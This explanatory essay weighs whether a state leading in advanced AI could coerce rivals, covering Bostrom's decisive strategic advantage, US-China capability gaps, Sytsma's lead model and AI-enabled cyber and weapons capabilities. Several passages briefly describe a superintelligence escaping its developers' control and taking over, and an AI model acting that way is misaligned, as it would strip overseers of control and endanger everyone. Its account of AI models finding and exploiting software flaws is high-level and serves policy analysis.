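# Whether a state that leads in advanced AI could coerce others, and how values on safety and control change the risk

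## The claim that the first state with advanced AI could dominate others

Since the mid-2010s, some philosophers, technology executives and government officials have argued that the first state to build artificial intelligence much more capable than its rivals' could impose its will on all of them. In the United States, people have used this argument to justify faster construction of data centres, lighter regulation and limits on China's access to advanced chips. A government that believes the argument also has a reason to take risks it would otherwise refuse, because it fears that coming second might end the country's independence.

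### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed test. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it has already arrived.

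An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, which then helps build its successor faster. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the engineering that coding agents (programs that write and run software with little supervision) now do for AI developers. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

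Misuse is harm done with AI that obeys the people who control it, while loss of control is harm done by AI that its developers can no longer direct or stop. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 lists malicious use, such as cyberattacks, separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A state that used obedient AI to coerce its neighbours would be misusing it in this sense, even if its own laws allowed it. An AI out of control could do great damage without being hostile to anyone, for instance by consuming resources that people need while it pursues some other goal.

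### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of "technological and other advantages" great enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination", which requires much more than being the strongest country. Bostrom wrote of a "project" rather than a state, so the holder might be a company, a coalition or the AI itself.

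He asked how one project could get so far ahead when followers usually catch up by copying or spying. He looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb and the satellite, and found that the second country was between about one month and five years behind the first. A lead of that size matters little if AI improves over decades, but it could matter a great deal if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks or months.

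Bostrom used a simple model to explain why such a jump might happen. The rate at which a system improves equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it (he called this "optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's capability, O the optimization power and R the recalcitrance. While people do the work, O may stay roughly constant. Once the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, O rises with I, so gains in capability help produce further gains. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months until this crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover capability has grown a thousandfold. He offered these numbers only to show the shape of the curve. They depend on the assumption that improvement gets easier as the system gets better,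 and he granted that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave.

Growth of this kind can turn a modest head start into a large one. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months ahead of the next, it has superintelligence while the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought the leader could use that interval to disable competing projects and make its position permanent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sketches a similar route in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. In this scenario, the first group to automate AI research extends its lead, interferes with its adversaries' AI programmes, and builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

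The claim depends on how fast AI advances. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued this in an online reading group on the book, in the session that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A superpower starts with far more resources and so needs a smaller gain in productivity, but it also faces rivals with armies, spies and nuclear weapons.

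### How the claim reached governments

On 1 September 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI "will be the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Some outlets interpreted the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world, which Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) attributed to excitement. In the same talk, Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how, according to the Associated Press's *Putin* (2017).

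China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced in the same year that it aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, argues that American fears of losing a race began with that plan and that AI companies then spread the fear for their own reasons. By its account, members of the Biden administration took up Bostrom's idea after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the idea became urgent because they also believed that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

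The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners approved the report. They asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a defence rating that would put the project's supplies ahead of other orders. They defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that they had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The proposal was nevertheless in line with political opinion in Washington, where Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes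 race to AGI* (2025) found a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little intention to regulate.

President Donald Trump made the claim on 14 September 2026, saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was responding to AI industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for slower development and better regulation. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that he added that the United States was ahead of China "and all others". China's Foreign Ministry also criticised the calls for a slowdown.

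People mean different things by winning. Bostrom meant the power to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a widely read 2024 essay, that he expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage". For David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan likewise ties "global dominance" to wide adoption of American products. A country could win in Sacks's sense, which is mostly about market share, and still be unable to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

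### From a lead to coercion

Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, divides the American case for racing to build advanced AI into four theses: that AI able to give a superpower a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment, that American dominance would be good, and that racing remains the best option once other countries react. People debating the case tend to focus on the fourth thesis and assume the other three. Judging the danger of coercion by any state requires slightly different questions.

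A state could dominate others only if its lead in AI were large and lasting. A three-month lead gives a state very little power to dictate terms if its rival soon catches up, and some analysts think espionage alone would make any advantage short-lived. The leading state would also need more than better models, which are of limited use without the chips to run many copies of them and the factories and armed forces to act on what they produce.

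For the claim to hold, a lasting lead must also give the leading state military superiority. That may not take much against a state without nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear power, the leading state would have to prevent devastating retaliation, perhaps by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures.

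Even then, the leader's threats would work only if the other side believed them and preferred giving in to resisting. Strategists call this compellence, which uses threats to make another state act, while deterrence uses them to stop it from acting. Mateusz points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three wars as failures.

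A rival government that expects to fall behind for good has a motive to sabotage the leader's data centres, or to go to war while it still has a chance. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over what still looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

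A leading state might also not want to use its power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union or bomb its nuclear programme, although prominent intellectuals such as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. It is doubtful whether the United States could have succeeded. One member of the 2014 reading group thought a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow, might have been enough for world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Bostrom attributed such restraint partly to cost and partly to caution about irreversible acts. He also thought AI could weaken it, since a state able to disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be far more tempted to strike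 first.

Finally, the leading state could use AI to coerce others only if the AI did what the state wanted. If a superintelligence escaped control and took over, it would hold the decisive advantage over its makers as well as their rivals.

If leads turn out to be short, or nuclear deterrents hold, the risk of coercion falls. The risk of losing control of an AI stays the same, because a developer doesn't need a lead to build a system it cannot stop, and two equally advanced states could each build one. Mateusz adds that an AI might be able to wreck or take over human civilisation and still be useless for reliably shifting the geopolitical order in one side's favour. An AI attack that destroyed most of humanity and the AI itself would be a catastrophe, even though it would fall short of world domination.

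### Why the United States and China are the main case

Only two states are near the front. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined computing power of linked AI chips) in May 2025, and China had about 15 percent. American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three. Such figures date quickly, and the gap in models is narrower than the gap in chips. In Tuquero (2026), *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, experts put Chinese models just a few months behind. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and they have a dangerous dispute over Taiwan, so each has reason to fear what the other might do with a lead.

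Private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States, so "a state's lead" is partly shorthand. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed that the government cannot count on the companies to cooperate. In China, Segal writes, there is little question that the Communist Party is in command.

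Other states figure in the argument mostly through their relations with the United States and China. Taiwan supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips, which makes it valuable to both superpowers and raises the stakes of any crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by securing part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Several could be allies in a race. Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies seek military superiority through AI and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it.

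Countries outside any such coalition, with neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons, would be the easiest targets, and pressuring them would not require a superweapon. Segal notes that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A government with authority over those companies could do the same for its own purposes. Russia trails in AI but has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so a state seeking domination in Bostrom's sense would have to overcome Russia's deterrent as well as that of its main competitor.

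## How large the lead is and whether it would last

American developers still build the most capable AI models, and most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind. The American lead in computing power is larger than the lead in model capability. Nobody has a good measure of which economy benefits more from AI. How long the American lead would last depends mainly on whether better AI helps the leader improve its models faster than rivals can copy them.

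### Months between comparable models

The usual way to measure a lead is to find out when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

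Government testers got similar results in 2026. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the real gap might be widening. In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Anthropic model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a smaller gap in cyber skills, putting the two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

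The gap looks wider on long and difficult tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. They also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. These tests were preliminary and measured only one kind of skill, though it is one that armies and spies care about.

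The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a gap in months can mean either how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost eight points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, a Chinese developer would need more than six months to match GPT-5.5 Pro.

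Reports that give the gap as a percentage make the United States and China look almost equal. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), found that the gap had "effectively closed" and that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

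Months are a more useful measure than percentages for judging whether one state could get far ahead of another, because a gap of a few percent can represent many months of work. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) were eight points behind the best closed ones, or about 5 percent of the top score. OpenAI needed more than eight months to gain those eight points, going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test is too easy, because every good model then scores near the maximum.

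### Computing power, unreleased models and deployment

The United States has its clearest advantage in computing power. In May 2025 it had about five times as much as China, according to Segal's figures. There is also a gap in the computing used to train individual models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative. Moonshot used about a sixteenth as many to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored within five points of GPT-5.

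A country with far fewer chips can therefore stay close in model quality, but it will struggle to run as many copies of its models. Moonshot had so little computing power in July 2026 that it stopped taking new subscribers, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a university summary of a South China Morning Post report. Such a shortage would matter far more if AI did most of a country's research, office work or military planning, because every running copy of a model needs chips. Two states could have equally good models while one ran ten times as many copies.

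Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. That delay of nearly four months was about equal to the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded between the United States and China. Since most Chinese developers publish their models, secrecy probably hides more American capability than Chinese. Unreleased models matter most if AI is speeding up AI research, because a company can use a model in its own laboratory long before customers or foreign governments see it.

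Deployment, meaning how widely people and organisations use AI, is the hardest part of the lead to measure. China may be doing better on deployment than its models' scores suggest. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which cheap, open Chinese models attract users, and their use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, making Qwen the largest family there. The Chinese government is also pushing AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public services through its "AI Plus" programme, according to Brookings. But the number of model variants is a poor measure of how much more a factory or hospital gets done.

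A benchmark measures only what one copy of a model can do on a test, but the most common mistake in this debate is to treat a gap in benchmark scores as a gap in power. When a Chinese model scores within 3 percent of the best American one, some commentators conclude that the American lead is gone, even if the Chinese developer is turning customers away for lack of chips. Others conclude that the United States is about to dominate when the gap widens to nine months, even though a model doesn't affect the balance of power until somebody uses it.

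### What erodes a lead

Open-weight releases currently do little to reduce the American lead, even though they let rivals use a developer's work for free. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored about nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American developers can study and build on them too.

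Chinese developers can also learn from closed models through distillation, which involves asking a model large numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). US agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributed China's progress to more efficient methods as well as distillation. Chinese laboratories have a strong incentive to develop such methods because they are short of chips.

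The White House, Congress and American AI companies began to act against distillation in 2026. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique that American companies are calling theft and a security threat. A follower can only copy answers from a model it can reach. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, they would prevent this copying but give up the revenue that pays for their chips.

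Theft could erase a lead in models much faster. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copied them would have the model itself. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model needs only enough suitable chips to run it. Stolen research methods could be even more useful, since a model goes out of date within months. Neither kind of theft would give China more chips, so the United States could lose its advantage in models and still run more copies.

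That is why American policy has concentrated on hardware, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese companies can buy less advanced chips at home, but, as the China analyst Paul Triolo said in Egypt Independent, "they can't get the volume." Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026 executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu publicly doubted that China could catch up and blamed the chip controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 five months later, so their pessimism about models, at least, was premature.

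Chip sales could reduce the American advantage. President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest design, but Beijing had not cleared the imports when Egypt Independent reported on them. Buying H200s would ease China's shortage but take orders away from the Chinese chipmakers that Beijing wants to become good enough to replace Nvidia. Each sale earns the United States money and keeps Chinese companies dependent on an American supplier, but it reduces the part of the American lead that is hardest to copy or steal.

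### Why a short lead could matter more when research speeds up

At today's pace of AI progress, a six-month lead may be too short to change the balance of power, but it would matter more if progress sped up. If AI made research four times faster, a developer six months ahead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two years. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is 28 points, about the gap between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

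A smaller change of this kind has already happened. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Before then, the top score on the index rose by about six points a year, and since then it has risen by 14 points a year. China's average lag of seven months meant a gap of three or four points at the old pace, and means a gap of about eight at the new one. China's models could therefore fall further behind in capability even if the lag in months stayed the same.

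The fourfold figure is a guess, but it falls within the range that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025. They estimated that automating AI research might make software progress three to six times faster. Chips and power stations wouldn't be built any sooner, and experiments need chips, so AI progress overall might speed up less than software progress. The follower could also automate its own research six months after the leader. It would then stay six months behind, and the gap in capability would be large for as long as progress remained fast. The lead would grow in months only if the leader's better AI kept speeding up its research more than the follower's AI did.

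### Sytsma's model of a lead that feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot catch up. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how much they use it, and the hardware gap (Δh) is the difference in their capacity to run it. All three are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

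Each gap changes over time according to an equation:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β Δz

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × max(0, Δz − Δh)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the gap depends on the other terms. A negative lambda (λ) means a gap tends to close as the follower copies, catches up or builds. A positive λx means better AI directly speeds up the leader's progress, as in an intelligence explosion. Beta (β) measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, and rho (ρ) measures how much use increases as AI improves. Mu (μ) measures how much of an income gap (Δy) turns into extra hardware. Tau (τ) slows deployment when the leader doesn't have the hardware for it. In that case the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation.

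Suppose hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close on its own. A technology gap can still keep a deployment gap open, because better AI gets more use, and the deployment gap can keep the technology gap open, because the leader learns from that use. Both gaps grow if this loop is stronger than the two tendencies to close:

β × ρ > λx × λz

In a case Sytsma calls the "scaling wall", the leader learns little from use and better AI spreads slowly (β = 0.05, ρ = 0.1), while the gaps would close quickly on their own (λx = λz = −0.25). The leader's advantage fades because βρ is 0.005, which is less than λxλz, at 0.0625. In the "development flywheel" case, the gaps would close almost as quickly on their own (λx = λz = −0.2), but the leader learns a great deal from use and better AI spreads fast (β = ρ = 0.9). Here βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is only 0.04, so the gaps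 grow even though the follower is good at copying.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn more only by buying more hardware with its extra income, so the test changes. The gaps then grow if β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). The table applies both tests to Sytsma's four example cases, using the version of his model in which investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

| Case | β × ρ | λx × λz | If hardware is plentiful | β × μ | λx × (λh + μ) | If hardware is scarce |
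|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Gaps close | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gaps grow | 0.01 | 0.015 | Gaps close slowly |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Gaps grow | 0.09 | 0.02 | Gaps grow |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | Gaps grow | 0.015 | 0.005 | Gaps grow |

In the "stable gap" case, scarce hardware stops the leader from pulling away, but the gap then takes about 30 years to halve, so the follower would hardly notice the improvement. Scarce hardware slows the flywheel a lot but doesn't stop it. The logarithm of the leader's advantage doubles in about a year when hardware is plentiful, which turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one, and in more than four years when hardware is scarce. In the intelligence explosion, the loop between use and learning is weak, and the gaps grow because λx is positive.

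Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps eventually closed in about 20 percent of them. The length of the head start barely changed that share and mostly affected how extreme the outcome became. A hundredfold income gap appeared within 20 years in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent of runs with a two-year head start and fast investment. A gap that size requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. In many other runs that met Sytsma's definition of a decisive advantage, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

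Self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx) was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. This result depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, and with his other settings every positive value makes the gaps grow. If he had set the upper limit at 0.10, only a quarter of the range would have been positive and far more runs would have ended in convergence. He derived the limit of 0.50 from a fourfold speed-up in software progress, assuming that half of that progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. He offers both fractions as simplifications. The percentages describe the model under these choices and are not forecasts for the United States and China.

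In Sytsma's model, extreme dominance is likely if AI progress feeds on itself in a way that rivals cannot quickly copy, and rare otherwise. Judging by the range, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In what he calls "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies, and slows both its research and its building of data centres. The strongest version prevented only 11.5 percent of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-reinforcing AI progress, and delayed the rest by little more than a year. It prevented 92.8 percent of the gaps that did not involve such progress, although that figure comes from only about 80 runs. Strong denial worked better against self-reinforcing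 progress if the follower acted near the beginning, when it prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. Keeping the leader's products out of other countries' markets did much less in either case. Sytsma did not simulate controls like America's on chips, which the leader is using to hold back the follower.

He assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, that the parameters never change, that no alliance forms against the leader, and that AI always does what its operators want. Because of the last assumption, the model leaves out loss of control, which could destroy the leader's advantage and much else. Loss of control might become more likely if a government hurried deployment to strengthen the loops he describes.

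### Whether AI will spread or let one country outgrow the rest

History supports the view that leads fade. Economists call inventions such as steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because many industries can use them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from such technologies by adopting them widely, whether or not they invented them. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the decades around 1900 because it trained many more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and standard parts across its industries. Japan became a leader in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

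If Ding is right about AI, the seven-month gap between models matters less than how many engineers, managers and officials in each country can apply AI. Better models alone would not lead to wider use, which in Sytsma's terms means a low ρ. A country with cheap, slightly older models could get richer faster than one with the best models and companies that are slow to adopt them. On this view, China's open models and its AI Plus programme make sense as a strategy even if Chinese laboratories never reach the frontier.

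This history may not apply to AGI, because earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them. AGI could do the engineers' work, and might redesign a company's procedures too, so a country with enough chips could make up for a shortage of skilled workers. It would still have to deal with regulators, unions, old buildings and customers who prefer people. Sytsma based his estimate of how fast deployment gaps close partly on smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10 to 50 percent of users. AGI might spread faster, but there is no direct evidence yet.

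Davidson went further in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), published by Forethought. He argued, as Sytsma summarises it, that faster growth could make one country dominant through the size of its economy alone. A six-month lag produces a larger gap when both economies grow faster. Suppose the follower's economy is always where the leader's was six months earlier. If both grow by 3 percent a year, the leader's economy is about 1.5 percent larger. If both double every year, it is 41 percent larger, and if both double every month, it is 64 times as large.

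A country could overtake everyone else with slower growth than that. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, and outgrows all other countries at the rate behind Sytsma's hundredfold gap. It would produce half of the world's output in about five years and 90 percent in a little over 14. No large economy has grown that much faster than the rest for that long. The leader would need mines, factories and power stations as well as software, and some of its materials would come from countries with a reason to stop selling them. Allies and trading partners would also learn from its products. Davidson's scenario therefore requires the leader to turn AI into physical production much faster than the technology spreads abroad, which takes more than a good AI model and a few months' lead. Sytsma leaves open whether a country that managed this could also dominate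 others politically or militarily, and writes that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance".

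## Whether a lead would give military superiority over a nuclear-armed rival

A country whose economy outgrew all others could afford enormous armed forces, but its cities would still be exposed to nuclear attack. Better AI could also strengthen its military through cyber operations, faster weapons research, autonomous weapons, and quicker intelligence and targeting. The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. Any of these gains might help the leader win a conventional war. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would also have to stop almost every warhead the rival could fire back, and no AI system has yet shown an ability close to that.

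### Cyber operations

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported that the model, when told to, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years.

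Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated network attack that British testers later gave to Kimi K3. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, six more than the next best model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Nobody was defending the simulated network, however, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test shows that AI can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once it is inside, but a military network whose operators are watching for intruders is a much harder target.

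A cyberattack requires a flaw in the target's software and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to write exploits. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and finds the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The model's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

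Defenders can use the same skills. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that companies could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had comparable models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, estimated that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

Governments are also interested in attack. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, was using Claude Mythos offensively with about six Anthropic engineers on site. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that within three weeks parts of the agency had lost access to the model's successor. A political dispute can therefore keep American intelligence agencies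 from using the world's best model even when the United States has it.

Past cyberattacks have done less damage than people feared. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that none has disabled a whole society, although Russia had strong reasons to try in Ukraine. James Fearon, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers a more worrying case, in which one state clears every intruder out of its own systems and disables its enemy's communications at the same time. Its conventional forces would then have a great advantage for a while, but Fearon does not know whether this case is realistic. The leader would also have to act fast, since its lead in cyber skills is only months.

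### Faster weapons research

In the boldest projection, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask readers of *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, to imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years would then bring a hundred years' worth of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went on patrol, the science of detecting submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners had expected it to be when the boats retired. Pruet and colleagues write that no institution is prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

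The paper presents the tenfold speed-up as an assumption. AI has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, but researchers also have to test a submarine detector at sea, which takes ships, instruments and time. In the paper's own example, better superconductors would make it easier to build sensors that pick up the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. AI was showing promise in the search for such materials when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

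Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold rate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science down, because a model that predicts well from a wrong theory may keep researchers attached to that theory. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large speed-up is getting stronger but concede that there are very few measurements.

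### Autonomous weapons

Drones have changed several recent wars without anything like AGI. According to Fearon, early and skilful use of them helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. More capable AI might direct swarms of drones faster than human commanders could react. Weisiger accepts that such swarms could overwhelm local defences, but he expects the advantage to fade. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple netting. So many weapons can now reach the battlefield that no machine survives there for long. An army of autonomous weapons would therefore need constant replacements, and its strength would depend on its factories as much as on its software.

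If both sides had such weapons, Fearon guesses that defenders would benefit more. An attacker has to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and more accurate fire make that more dangerous. If only one state had them, it could gain more, at least until its enemy adapted.

### Intelligence and targeting

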